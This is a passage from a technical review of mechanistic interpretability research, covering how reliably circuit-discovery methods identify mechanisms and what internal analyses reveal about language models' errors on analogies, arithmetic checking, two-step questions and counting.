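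They also replaced what the added heads had read at the object's position with the corresponding information for "snack", leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. This restored the right name in 107 cases. When they repeated the replacement but held the S-Inhibition outputs fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. The object therefore affects the answer partly through the inhibition signal and partly by other routes. The experiment doesn't show why "bone" has this effect, but it fits Moghadasi and Ghaderi's observation that GPT-2's failures cluster on particular objects.

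Altered keys can also cause errors. Five heads in the first layer change the representation of the right name, and later MLPs develop that change further. The Name Movers then retrieve the right name less strongly, while the Negative Name Movers, which suppress the names they find, retrieve it more strongly. Copying only the keys at the right name's position into the original circuit reproduced the 35 errors traced to altered keys, and altering the keys at other positions reproduced none.

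Both causes belong to the gating stage, since the model has the right name available but favors the other one. This is unusually detailed evidence about natural errors. However, the tests show that the altered signals are sufficient in a reduced circuit, where most attention heads are fixed at their average values. In the full model, other heads could strengthen or offset these signals. The extension also fails to reproduce 56 of the 225 errors, and those 56 may have different causes.

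### Different circuits for the same computation

The search for the 63 additions might have ended with a different set that worked as well. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues studied this kind of variation in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). They used a copying task in which the model sees a random sequence of words, then the start of it again, and has to supply the next word. They varied only how common the words were in the model's training data, and ran ACDC three times for each frequency band and for a mixed control. This gave 75 circuits across five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

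Each circuit worked about as well on the other bands as on its own, although the circuits looked specialised, with larger circuits for rare words and different connections for different bands. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99% of circuit performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also had little effect on the result. Even repeated runs on the same band produced different circuits that did the same job.

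Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialisation. They attribute it to the way ACDC removes connections one by one. Many connections are dispensable as long as others remain, and small differences in the data decide which of them ACDC removes first. To check that their tests could detect real specialisation, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Ablation confirmed that the rules used different parts of the model, and the tests detected the difference. The tests could still have missed specialisation at particular word positions or in features inside a component, because each connection counted as one unit across the whole prompt.

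A common shortcut in testing makes it easy to overlook the many possible circuits. Researchers often keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, not just the connections the search selected. In this study, the shortcut raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so much of a circuit's apparent performance may come from connections outside it.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) goes further by deliberately searching for alternative circuits. Its method penalises each new circuit for overlapping with earlier ones. On several common benchmark tasks, it found circuits that shared little structure but were each small, faithful and complete. If this result holds, a successful circuit shows one way the model can do the task, and other parts of the model may be able to do it too.

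The components of a circuit also depend on the search method. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ran EAP-IG and a related method, relevance patching, on six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared only 23% of their combined components, while two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks shared 56%. A circuit's components could therefore depend more on the method than on the task.

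### When the task changes slightly

Different circuits can do the same job, so a difference in structure alone does not show that a model uses different mechanisms for two kinds of prompt. Running each circuit on the other circuit's prompts is a more direct test. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* applies this test to 136 pairs of task versions in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The versions differ in sentence structure, number of items or subject matter.

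| Result of the swap | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both circuits work on the other version | 43 |
| Only one does | 86 |
| Neither does | 7 |

The one-way results could mean that the circuit for a harder version contains what the easier version needs plus something extra, or that two different mechanisms overlap. Any drop in faithfulness larger than the expected sampling noise counted as a failure, so a failure could be small, but some were large. One task lists which object is in which box and then asks about one box. In Qwen, a circuit found on questions about the first item had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. A likely reason is that models rely on different signals at different places in a list, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues found.

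Results on the copying task were different, probably because Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only how common the words were. GPT-2's John and Mary circuit gave an intermediate result. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cites an earlier study in which the model reused this circuit on altered prompts but with additional input connections. The paper concludes that researchers shouldn't assume either that a circuit will be reused in a new setting or that it will fail there.

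A circuit can also combine largely unrelated mechanisms. The researchers who ran the 136 comparisons mixed equal numbers of addition problems and box questions, then looked for a single circuit in Llama. The circuit they found had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, but it could not be identified from these scores as a combination of two circuits. Circuits found on each task alone failed on the other, with scores of −0.17 and 0.12. Of the connections in the mixed circuit, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit.

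This matters for errors because the wrong answers in a dataset may have several causes, and averaging over them could produce a circuit that describes none of those causes well. The proposed solution is to group prompts by which connections matter for each, then search for a circuit in each group. In the seven pairs where neither circuit had worked on the other version, the grouping separated the two versions well. Circuits from these groups showed a clear division in four of the seven pairs, compared with two for random groups. For the other 129 pairs, the grouping was not consistently better than chance, so it seems to detect only the clearest differences.

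### Parts that every task needs

Even a stable circuit may reveal little about a particular task. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, Li and Subramani listed the 10% of attention heads and MLPs that mattered most, then formed a common set from those that appeared in at least half the lists. The EAP-IG circuits were consistent by this measure, since in a typical case 89% of the components on one prompt's list belonged to the common set.

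They then ablated each task's circuit and measured accuracy on all six tasks. If circuits are specific, removing a task's own circuit should lower its accuracy more than removing another task's circuit. The difference averaged 0.7 percentage points with EAP-IG and 5.4 with relevance patching. Removing the circuit for a multiple-choice test lowered accuracy on unrelated tasks about as much as removing their own circuits did.

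Most of the overlap is in MLPs. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks. Of these, 14 were whole MLPs and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. The shared components may do general work that any answer depends on. Addition was an exception, since ablating the components found only in its circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on other tasks.

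Circuits made of individual MLP neurons gave the opposite result. They were specific to their task, with differences of 27 to 29 points, but only about 4% of the neurons on one prompt's list recurred across at least half the prompts. In the one model where they were tested, sparse autoencoder features behaved much like neurons. So there may be no level of detail at which a circuit is both consistent across prompts and specific to its task.

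Changing a whole component to fix one kind of error could therefore easily disturb other abilities. Li and Subramani note that their results apply less directly to methods that adjust only one direction in a component's activations.

### Heads with the right look and the wrong effect

Another shortcut is to identify a head by its attention pattern. A head that attends to "Mary" from the end of the sentence looks like a Name Mover, and one that attends to the repeated "John" looks like an S-Inhibition Head. Xu sorted heads this way in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. Xu also tested three tasks besides the John and Mary sentences, and compared the ablations with ablations of the same number of random heads from the same layers.

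In Pythia, removing the five heads that looked most like Name Movers raised accuracy by 7 percentage points. Removing random heads raised it by 2.7 points on average, with a wide spread, so there was no sign that the lookalikes helped the model answer correctly. Xu suggests that earlier heads encode the answer first, and that the later heads attend to "Mary" as a result.

But removing Pythia's Name Mover lookalikes did have an effect when its S-Inhibition lookalikes were also removed. Removing the S-Inhibition lookalikes alone caused a 33-point drop. Removing both groups caused a 53-point drop, and the model then favoured "John" on average. The Name Mover lookalikes seem to belong to a backup route, which ablating them alone cannot reveal.

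Some heads that look useful actually lower accuracy. In another task, the prompt states which cities two people live in and then asks about one of them. Pythia answered 49% of these prompts correctly. Xu chose the five heads that attended most to the right city, and removing them raised accuracy to 86%. Removing any one of them alone raised accuracy by 13 to 23 points. These heads attended to the wrong city nearly as much as the right one, and four of the five attended mainly to the first word of the prompt.

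A similar selection in OLMo contained three heads that helped, one that interfered and one that made almost no difference, so Xu recommends ablating heads one at a time. Comparisons with random heads were just as important. Removing five selected first-layer heads in OLMo cut accuracy at continuing sequences, such as days of the week, by 81 points. Removing five random heads from that layer cut it by 58, which suggests that most of the damage came from disrupting the first layer, whichever heads were removed.

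Even heads that pass several causal tests may not have the function they are labeled with. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, looked for heads in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that seemed to select an operation, such as adding or subtracting times. One candidate was head 0.0 in Qwen2.5 7B. Its group of heads was necessary for the task and contained readable information about it. Restoring the head's activation while the model read the prompt undid 82% of the damage from ablation.

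If this head carried an instruction to add, moving its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should have made the model add. The transfer raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21, but the corresponding rise was 1.34 in a control where both prompts used the same operation. The activation carried something general about its original prompt rather than a specific instruction to add. In the main results table, eight heads or groups of heads could repair their own prompts, but none transferred an operation.

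Quirke leaves open the possibility that such instructions exist. The same type of intervention with a known task signal raised success in Qwen from 27% to 80% when the new prompt left the task open, but failed when the prompt asked for something else. The negative results could therefore mean either that the heads don't carry an operation or that an explicit instruction in the prompt is too strong to override in this way.

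### Dead salmon

Interpretability methods, including some causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights, which have not learned anything. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that the field is open to the same kind of mistake as earlier brain-scan research. Neuroscientists once put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations, and standard analyses of the time identified regions of its brain that seemed to predict social emotions.

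They demonstrate this with probes trained at each layer of BERT, an older language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer. They then did the same with 100 copies of BERT that had random weights, and at no layer did the real model's probe do significantly better than the copies' probes. A random network still gives different words different vectors, so a probe can learn which words tend to appear in positive reviews. Its accuracy then reflects the input and the probe's own training more than anything BERT has learned.

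The same comparison supported some other claims. Probes for parts of speech beat the random copies in BERT's middle layers. In Pythia-160M, probes that predicted a place's location from its name clearly beat the copies in the final layers. However, much of that information was already in the word vectors before the first layer.

The proposed remedy is a standard statistical test. Researchers apply their whole method to B randomised networks as well as the real one and calculate

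p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

A small p means the result would be unlikely if the network had not learned the structure in question. With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The score could be a probe's accuracy or a circuit's faithfulness. Instead of randomising the whole network, researchers can scramble one block of layers, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained model, and each comparison rules out a different explanation. Zhang and colleagues' random extensions and Xu's random heads follow the same logic on a smaller scale.

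An explanation that beats a random network may still not be the only one that fits. Méloux and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny model whose input X is 0 or 1. Parts A and B each copy X, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces the model perfectly with B set to 0, as does one containing only B with A set to 0, and so does the full circuit. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't settle the choice, because the two single-part circuits are the same size.

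Further interventions show which circuit is correct. If researchers set A to 1 while X is 0, the model outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B still predicts 0. Doing the same with B rules out the circuit containing only A. Only the circuit with both parts makes the right prediction every time. Méloux and colleagues say that until someone runs those tests, researchers should report all the circuits that fit.

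They ask researchers to state which behaviour and inputs they are explaining, how well the best explanation fits, and which alternatives remain. They also ask for a measure of uncertainty, for example from repeating the search on resampled prompts or with different random seeds. Much of this takes little compute, since the tests can often reuse saved activations. They exempt exploratory work that only aims to generate hypotheses.

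One objection is that better methods will solve these problems without a new statistical framework. Méloux and colleagues reply that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. They don't dispute a second objection, that a network implements one particular algorithm, but point out that finding it requires evidence that rules out other algorithms.

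Natural errors can supply some of that evidence. The manual and EAP-IG circuits for GPT-2 each match more than 99% of its correct choices. They differ clearly only on its errors, where the manual circuit matches 15% and the EAP-IG circuit matches 42%. But errors are scarce on tasks a model does well, and the tiny example was easy because its designers knew where the two routes were. In a large network, the backup routes may depend on the prompt, and the problem of finding interventions that distinguish them is still unsolved.

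## What differs inside the model between right and wrong answers

To find out why a model fails, researchers can compare its natural errors with its successes on the same task. The comparison works best when the two sets of questions are alike. A model may get a question wrong because it never learned the fact, or get one right through a lucky association. Neither case reveals much about its reasoning, so some studies filter out such questions first. The studies here use short prompts, so errors in long written reasoning may have other causes.

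### Analogies

Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, studied prompts such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", which should end in "George Orwell". The model has to recognise the relation "author of" in the first pair, carry it past the linking word "as", and apply it to *1984*. The researchers built 50,000 analogies from a database of related pairs, leaving out relations with several right answers or answers that change over time. They tested Llama 2 13B, Gemma 7B and Qwen2.5 14B.

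They then filtered the analogies separately for each model:

- To check prior knowledge, they asked for each fact directly, as in "The author of 1984 is". They kept an analogy only if the model knew the facts behind both pairs.
- To rule out shortcuts, they deleted "Jane Austen" or the whole first pair from the prompt. If the model still answered "George Orwell", it did not need the analogy, so they dropped it.

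The models got 43 to 57% of the remaining analogies wrong even though they encoded the facts. For each model, Lee and colleagues sampled 500 correct and 500 incorrect cases.

They used attention knockout to stop the last word of the prompt, "to", from attending to earlier words. Blocking "Persuasion" made little difference. Blocking "Jane Austen" or "1984" in the middle to upper layers lowered accuracy on the correct cases and changed many of the wrong answers. Blocking "as" in the early to middle layers also changed many wrong answers, so the linking word may have contributed to the errors. For the wrong answers, though, they measured any change in the text rather than accuracy, so even a switch from one wrong name to another counted.

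The researchers also used Patchscopes, which has a model describe one of its own vectors, to examine the vectors at "Jane Austen" and "1984". They could decode facts about the person or book about equally often in correct and incorrect cases, but they could decode the relation "author of" much less often in the incorrect ones. The decoding prompt included the other half of the pair, so the model could have inferred some relations during decoding. That could raise the scores for both correct and incorrect cases, so the gap between them is more informative than either score alone.

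Two experiments tested whether the errors could be corrected. In the first, Lee and colleagues replaced the first pair of a failed analogy with the first pair of a successful one that had the same relation. They did this for the author, composer and official language relations. For the analogies that still failed, they copied the residual stream at the second entity ("Jane Austen" in the example) into the position of "as".

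| | Llama 2 13B | Gemma 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fixed by a new first pair | 32.3% | 38.4% | 35.6% |
| Remaining errors fixed by copying | 25.9% | 38.1% | 30.5% |
| Fixed in total | 49.8% | 61.9% | 55.3% |

The totals are lower than the sum of the first two rows because copying applies only to the errors that remain. In Llama, the new pair fixes 32.3% of the errors. Copying then fixes 25.9% of the remaining 67.7%, or 17.5% of the original errors, which brings the total to 49.8%.

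Only the copying repairs errors by changing the model's internals, and it fixed between 17.5 and 23.5% of all the errors. Even that range is probably too high, because the researchers tried every combination of a layer to copy from and a layer to copy into, and reported the one with the highest gain. Llama 2 13B has 40 layers, so there are 1,600 combinations, and the best result will partly reflect luck unless researchers check it on new analogies. The study also has no control in which the researchers copied an unrelated entity into "as".

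Replacing the first pair reveals less about where the fault lies because it changes the question. Any rewording would probably correct some answers, so a fair comparison would also swap in first pairs from other failed analogies. Still, 62 to 68% of the errors remained with a first pair that had worked in another analogy, which suggests that recognising the relation is not the only difficulty.

Some of these errors therefore seem to be failures of relation recognition, which the decoding and the replacement experiment both support. Others seem to be failures of payload transfer, with the relation as the payload. The evidence for transfer is weaker because it comes mostly from the copying experiment. Copying worked best from the early and middle layers of the second entity into the early layers of "as", which is consistent with the model needing several more layers to use the relation.

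In another experiment, Lee and colleagues asked chat versions of similar models which of two short stories was analogous to a third, when the wrong choice shared more of the third story's vocabulary. They counted how many words in two stories were each other's closest match inside the model. The analogous story had more such matches with the third story when the model answered correctly, but the wrong choice had more in most layers when the model answered wrongly. This is only a correlation, and the wrong choices in the failed questions may simply have been more misleading.

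### Checking a sum without redoing it

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) asked four small models whether worked solutions to simple arithmetic word problems were valid. The models usually noticed a mistake if the equation and the final sentence gave different results, such as 5 + 8 = 16 followed by an answer of 13. They usually missed it if both gave the same wrong result, such as 5 + 8 = 16 followed by an answer of 16.

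| Model | Only one result wrong | Both results wrong and equal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 59.0–60.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 98.5–99.0% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 86.4–87.7% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3 Mini 3.8B | 89.4–89.5% | 41.0% |

A model scored a point only if it rejected the faulty solution and accepted the correct version, so always answering "valid" would score zero. All four models could do the arithmetic, since they predicted the right result of every equation in the test.

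Bertolazzi and colleagues traced the problem to attention heads in the lower and middle layers, which they call consistency heads. At a digit of the final answer, these heads attend strongly to the corresponding digit of the equation's result if the two match. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, head 12.2 does this whether the shared result is right or wrong. The heads compare two numbers already in the text and don't check either against the model's own calculation.

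To test the heads' effect, the researchers took solutions that gave the same wrong result twice and replaced the attention patterns of six consistency heads in Qwen2.5 1.5B with those from solutions whose results disagreed. The model then rejected the faulty solutions far more often, and the other three models showed similar effects. The researchers multiplied the attention patterns by 3.1 to 3.4, which made the patch stronger than a normal one. As a control, they patched six random heads. The experiment shows that the consistency heads can control the verdict, but it may overstate how much they normally do.

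Timing may explain why the models don't compare the written result with their own. Probes could reliably read the correct result only in the higher layers, after the consistency heads had done their work. (Phi-3 was a partial exception, with a fairly readable result in the middle layers, and it also detected the most matching errors.)

The researchers therefore tried to repair the failure by moving information from a late layer to an early one. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, they took the residual stream from layer 22 at the first digit of the equation's result and added it to layer 1 at the second digit. Every result was between 10 and 19, so the first digit was always 1. The layer 22 vector at that digit should contain the model's prediction of the second digit, which is 3 in this example. The second digit in the solution is 6, so adding the vector there gives the later layers both numbers to compare.

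Accuracy on matching errors rose by about 81 percentage points, to roughly 93%, without a marked loss on solutions with a single wrong result. Qwen2.5-Math and Phi-3 also improved considerably, but Llama 3.2 only modestly. Bertolazzi and colleagues attribute Llama's modest gain to the simplicity of their method. Another possible reason is that Llama does not split numbers into single digits.

The evidence that this failure occurs at the comparison stage is fairly strong, because the heads' behaviour explains which mistakes the models miss and patching the heads changes the verdict. The evidence that the correct result arrives too late is weaker. A good control would add the layer-22 vector from a different sum, to check that the repair depends on the right number and not just on extra activity in an early layer.

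### Two-step questions and the problem of lateness

Researchers had already proposed lateness as an explanation for errors on questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to identify the performer, John Lennon, and then recall that his spouse was Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge entity, which connects the two facts but never appears in the prompt. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied six Llama and Pythia models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. They removed questions the model could answer by a shortcut and kept only the errors where it knew both facts separately.

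To name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", a model must first identify the bridge entity, John Lennon. Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes to find the first layer at which the bridge entity was readable at the position corresponding to "Imagine" in each question. In Llama 3 8B, it was readable in 46% of both correct and incorrect cases, but it first appeared at layer 8.9 on average in the correct cases and 11.9 in the incorrect ones. They suggested that when the model identifies Lennon late, the remaining layers may no longer contain the fact about his spouse.

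The pattern varied between models, however. The difference was only 0.2 layers in Llama 2 7B, and the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in the incorrect cases in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B. The right final answer was also readable at the end of the prompt in 33 to 65% of the errors. Lateness therefore cannot easily explain every failure, although Patchscopes may have completed part of the reasoning itself.

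To test their explanation, the researchers introduced back-patching. They took the vector at one position in a later layer, inserted it at the same position in an earlier layer, and ran the remaining layers again, so that layers the model had already used could process the vector a second time. For 32 to 66% of the errors, depending on the model and position, back-patching between at least one pair of layers produced the right answer.

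That range is an upper limit on what back-patching could achieve, because a 32-layer model has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, and success with any one pair was enough. Biran and colleagues didn't present it as a practical method, since nobody knows in advance which pair to use, and they expected having the model write out its steps to work far better. *Auto-Patching* (2025) uses a classifier to choose the changes automatically, which improved results on two-step questions in Llama 2.

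*When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?* (2026) reports a retest with an important control. The researchers tried 78 layer pairs, kept the best two, and compared each back-patch with one that used a vector from another prompt with a different answer. In two runs, these unrelated vectors did 78 to 96% as well as the prompt's own:

| Run | Layer 16 to 13: own / unrelated vector | Layer 19 to 10: own / unrelated vector |
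|---|---|---|
| First, 210 questions | 36.7% / 29.0% | 33.3% / 31.9% |
| Second, 420 questions | 38.8% / 36.0% | 40.0% / 31.2% |

In a third run with 420 new questions, the prompt's own vector did 8.6 percentage points better when transferred from layer 16 to layer 13, and 1.0 point worse from layer 19 to layer 10. The researchers conclude that effects of this size do not reliably show where the second step happens. The transfer from layer 16 to 13 may still have a small real effect, since it stayed ahead of its control throughout. But a back-patch that produces the right answer does not by itself show that the original computation was late.

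*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) gives better evidence that timing matters. In questions about the head of state of someone's country, Shi replaced the vector at the end of the country's description with the one the same model forms when it reads the country's name in a neutral sentence. Doing this in the early to middle layers raised accuracy on a set of test questions from 3–6% to 20–26%, but doing it in late layers didn't work. Naming the country in the question gave 22–34%, so the early replacement achieved most of the gain that came from naming the country.

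On a separate set of 213 questions, Shi inserted a new bridge entity, such as a different country, into the unmodified models. Qwen2.5 7B then gave the answer that fitted the new entity in 68% of cases, Llama 3 8B in 57% and Qwen3 8B in 58%. With nothing inserted, the models gave the answer that fitted the original entity in 51%, 43% and 45% of cases, respectively. The two sets of figures count different answers, so they do not measure how many errors the insertion corrected. In versions of the models that had learned the new facts through extra training, inserting the new entity raised accuracy from 21–28% to 35–55%. Inserting an unrelated entity gave 20% or less, which rules out the explanation that any disturbance would raise accuracy.

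Some of the errors therefore arise before the model looks up the second fact. But Shi supplied the bridge entity from outside, which would help whether the model had identified it too late, represented it in an unsuitable form or failed to identify it at all. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) provides evidence for an unsuitable form. As a model trained, its success on new two-step questions rose as bridge vectors taken from different contexts became more interchangeable. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) points instead to what the model encountered in training. For a held-out group of people, models almost always failed to combine two facts they could state separately, such as who someone's friend is and when that friend was born.

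The orderly sequence may not hold for longer questions either. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used Patchscopes on questions with two to four steps. On four-step questions, the final answer first became readable in Llama 3 8B at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. Two-step questions showed no such reversal. When the models got a question wrong despite knowing every fact, later entities in the chain were less readable, and the final answer often failed to stand out in the deeper layers. Liu and colleagues attribute these errors to weak recall and weak extraction of the answer, but they did not test this by repairing either one.

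Right and wrong answers also differ at the word for the first relation, such as "performer". For questions about chains of people, *Back Attention* (2025) reports that this position accounted for 1.66% of the patching effect in Llama 2 7B's correct answers and 5.43% in its errors. This may be because the result of the first step competes with the answer to the second.

The errors that Shi's replacement corrected most likely arose during relation recognition, because the later layers could use the bridge entity once it was available. For the remaining errors, the evidence doesn't strongly support any one stage, and "too late" is still only one of several explanations.

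### Late layers that favour the wrong word

In other failures, the difference between right and wrong answers appears close to the output. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) describes a model that was told not to use a certain word but sometimes used it anyway. The researchers replaced the residual stream at one position with its value from a run without the instruction. This changed almost nothing when done at layers up to 17.

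In later layers, the effect depended on whether the model had obeyed. When it had obeyed, the replacement raised the forbidden word's probability by up to 38 percentage points, so the late layers must have been suppressing the word. When it had disobeyed, the replacement lowered the probability by up to 15 points, so the instruction had made the word more likely. This is good evidence of a gating failure, but it does not identify the specific parts involved. Replacing a single layer's attention output changed the probability by at most 10 points.

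In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five models how many times "apple" appeared in a space-separated list that repeated it ten times. Qwen2.5 3B and 7B answered correctly. The other three always gave the same wrong number.

| Model | Answer | MLP layers that write the wrong answer | Probe score at those layers (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
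| Llama 3.2 1B | 8 | 14 | 0.997 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14 | 22 and 26 | 0.98 and 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8 | 24 | 0.977 |

The probes predicted the number of words from the residual stream at the end of the prompt. An R² of 1 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. Venkatesh concludes that these models represent the correct count and that a late MLP overwrites it with a fixed wrong answer.

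The probe evidence is weaker than the scores suggest. Venkatesh trained and tested the probes on only 13 prompts, with lists of 3 to 15 words. Longer lists make longer prompts, so a probe could predict the count from prompt length. Testing the probes on lists of equal length with different numbers of apples would show whether they rely on the count or on prompt length.

To identify the responsible MLPs, Venkatesh converted the residual stream into logits before and after each part of a layer and noted which number had the highest logit. In Llama 3.2 1B, the leading number was 12 before the layer 14 MLP and 8 afterwards. But 12 also led before that MLP for every other list length tested from 8 to 15, so the correct count was not leading for most of these lists. In Llama 3.2 3B, the layer 26 MLP changed the leading number from 10 to 14, but it did the same for lists of 11 and 12 words. "Overwriting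 the right answer" therefore describes the results for ten words better than those for other lengths.

If the rest of the model has already computed the right answer, removing the MLP should restore it. In the 1B model, Venkatesh replaced the layer 14 MLP's output with zeros. In the 3B model, Venkatesh replaced the layer 26 MLP's output with either zeros or its average output on lists of ten different words.

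| Correct count | 1B, unmodified | 1B, zeros | 3B, zeros | 3B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

In the 1B model, this fixed none of the errors and broke the one correct answer. In the 3B model, both replacements moved the logits towards the correct count at every length. With the average output, the answers were correct for 8, 9 and 11 words and off by one at the other lengths. The MLP contributes to the error, but removing it doesn't reliably produce the correct count.

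Separating the words in the list with commas, line breaks or vertical bars made the 3B model count ten words correctly, and the layer 26 MLP then pushed against the wrong answer instead of towards it. None of these separators helped the 1B model, though it did count correctly when the repeated item was the digit 0 or 1. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, the paper reports in one place that commas fixed the error and in another that none of the separators did.

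The 3B model's error most likely occurs at payload transfer, with a competing number outranking the correct one near the output. Assigning the 1B model's error to this stage is tentative, because the correct count was neither the leading number before the MLP nor the answer after the MLP was removed. Venkatesh used a single prompt for most conditions. The ten repetitions of each were not independent tests, because the model always produced its most likely next word and so gave the same output every time.

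## What fails when researchers disable parts of a model

Natural errors are hard to trace because nobody knows in advance which part of the model caused them. Researchers can avoid this problem by disabling a part themselves and studying the resulting mistakes. If a group of attention heads serves one stage of the model's reasoning, removing it should produce that stage's characteristic error and leave the other stages working. For example, a model without its gating heads should still recognise the names in a sentence but choose the wrong one.

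A drop in accuracy doesn't by itself show that the disabled part matters specifically to the task being tested, since almost any damage can lower accuracy. Researchers therefore also remove the same number of randomly chosen attention heads, and test tasks that shouldn't need the missing part. The most informative result is a double dissociation, a term from the study of brain injuries, in which removing one part harms the first task but not the second, and removing another part does the reverse. If both removals harmed the same task, that task might just be more fragile.

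### Recalling facts and reasoning

Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, looked for a double dissociation in Qwen2.5 7B using 30 recall questions, such as naming the capital of France, and 30 reasoning questions. Some reasoning questions required the model to work out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from a few translated sentences. The researchers sorted layers, heads and MLP neurons by how differently they responded to the two kinds of question, then disabled each group.

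| Disabled components | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning | −3% | −14% |
| Random, same number | −2% | −2% |

This is the expected pattern, but the evidence is thin. With 30 questions of each kind, a loss of 15% is four or five questions. A loss of 2% is less than one question, so the figures must be averages over several runs or something other than a simple count. The model also kept most of each ability after the researchers disabled the components that supposedly provide it. The abstract also mentions Llama and Mistral models, but the methods describe only Qwen, and the conclusion lists the other two as future work.

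In *Cognitive Mirrors*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on retrieval (finding information in the prompt) and recall of stored facts. They used probes to choose the heads for each ability, then reduced those heads' outputs to almost nothing. The table gives the share of answers that stayed close to the model's original answers, whether or not those answers were correct.

| Suppressed heads | Llama 3.1 8B: retrieval | Llama 3.1 8B: recall | Qwen3 8B: retrieval | Qwen3 8B: recall |
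|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.7% | 83.8% | 75.3% | 53.5% |
| Retrieval | 8.2% | 33.3% | 38.2% | 57.6% |
| Recall | 75.3% | 38.4% | 71.2% | 30.3% |

The double dissociation is clear in Qwen but not in Llama. Suppressing Llama's retrieval heads disrupted recall slightly more than suppressing its recall heads did. One possible reason is that the prompts included earlier questions and answers, so Llama may have needed its retrieval heads just to process a recall question.

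Results on logic problems also differed between models. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) removed heads that mark the boundaries between clauses, carry information within a clause, or look up whether a statement is true. In two Qwen3 models, this lowered accuracy much more than removing random heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing eight heads of any of these kinds lowered accuracy nearly as much as removing 64, so the roles did not separate cleanly. Mistral 7B lost much of its accuracy even when random heads were removed, so this test cannot show whether its heads have separate roles.

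### Planning errors in word problems

The mistakes themselves can show more than accuracy does. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, studied school maths problems in Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, and the question is how much she earns. Qu and Gomes divide the model's work into four stages:

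| Stage | Result in the example | Complete by layer |
|---|---|---|
| Schema abstraction | An amount arrives, two amounts are used up, and the rest is for sale | 22 |
| Operation planning | (x − y − z) · u | 36 |
| Operand binding | (16 − 3 − 4) · 2 | 40 |
| Computation | 18 | 80 |

Probes at the position just before the answer support three of these boundaries. Words such as "Janet" and "ducks" stop being readable at layer 22, the numbers from the question become readable at layer 40, and the final answer becomes readable between layer 40 and the last layer. A probe cannot easily test for the plan, because the same plan can take many equivalent forms, so Qu and Gomes patched activations between problems that differed by one operation. Replacing the activations for the whole question had its full effect before layer 22 but only 21% of that effect by layer 36, which suggests that the model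 had already taken the plan from the question by then.

To find the heads responsible for planning, Qu and Gomes added an irrelevant clause containing a number to each problem. Accuracy fell from 95% to 78%, even though the model wrote out its reasoning. In 720 of the wrong answers, the reasoning used the irrelevant number. For each of these, they took the first sentence that used the number and calculated how each head's attention to the irrelevant clause affected the likelihood of that sentence's first word. In layers 23 to 36, 163 heads made the word more likely and 134 made it less likely. These 297 planning heads are about 6% of the heads in the model.

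They then removed the heads while the model worked on ordinary problems that it had previously solved. The model again wrote out its reasoning.

| Removed heads | Problems still solved |
|---|---|
| 134 that worked against the irrelevant number | 47% |
| 163 that worked towards it | 6% |
| All 297 | 2% |
| 297 random heads from other layers | 98% |

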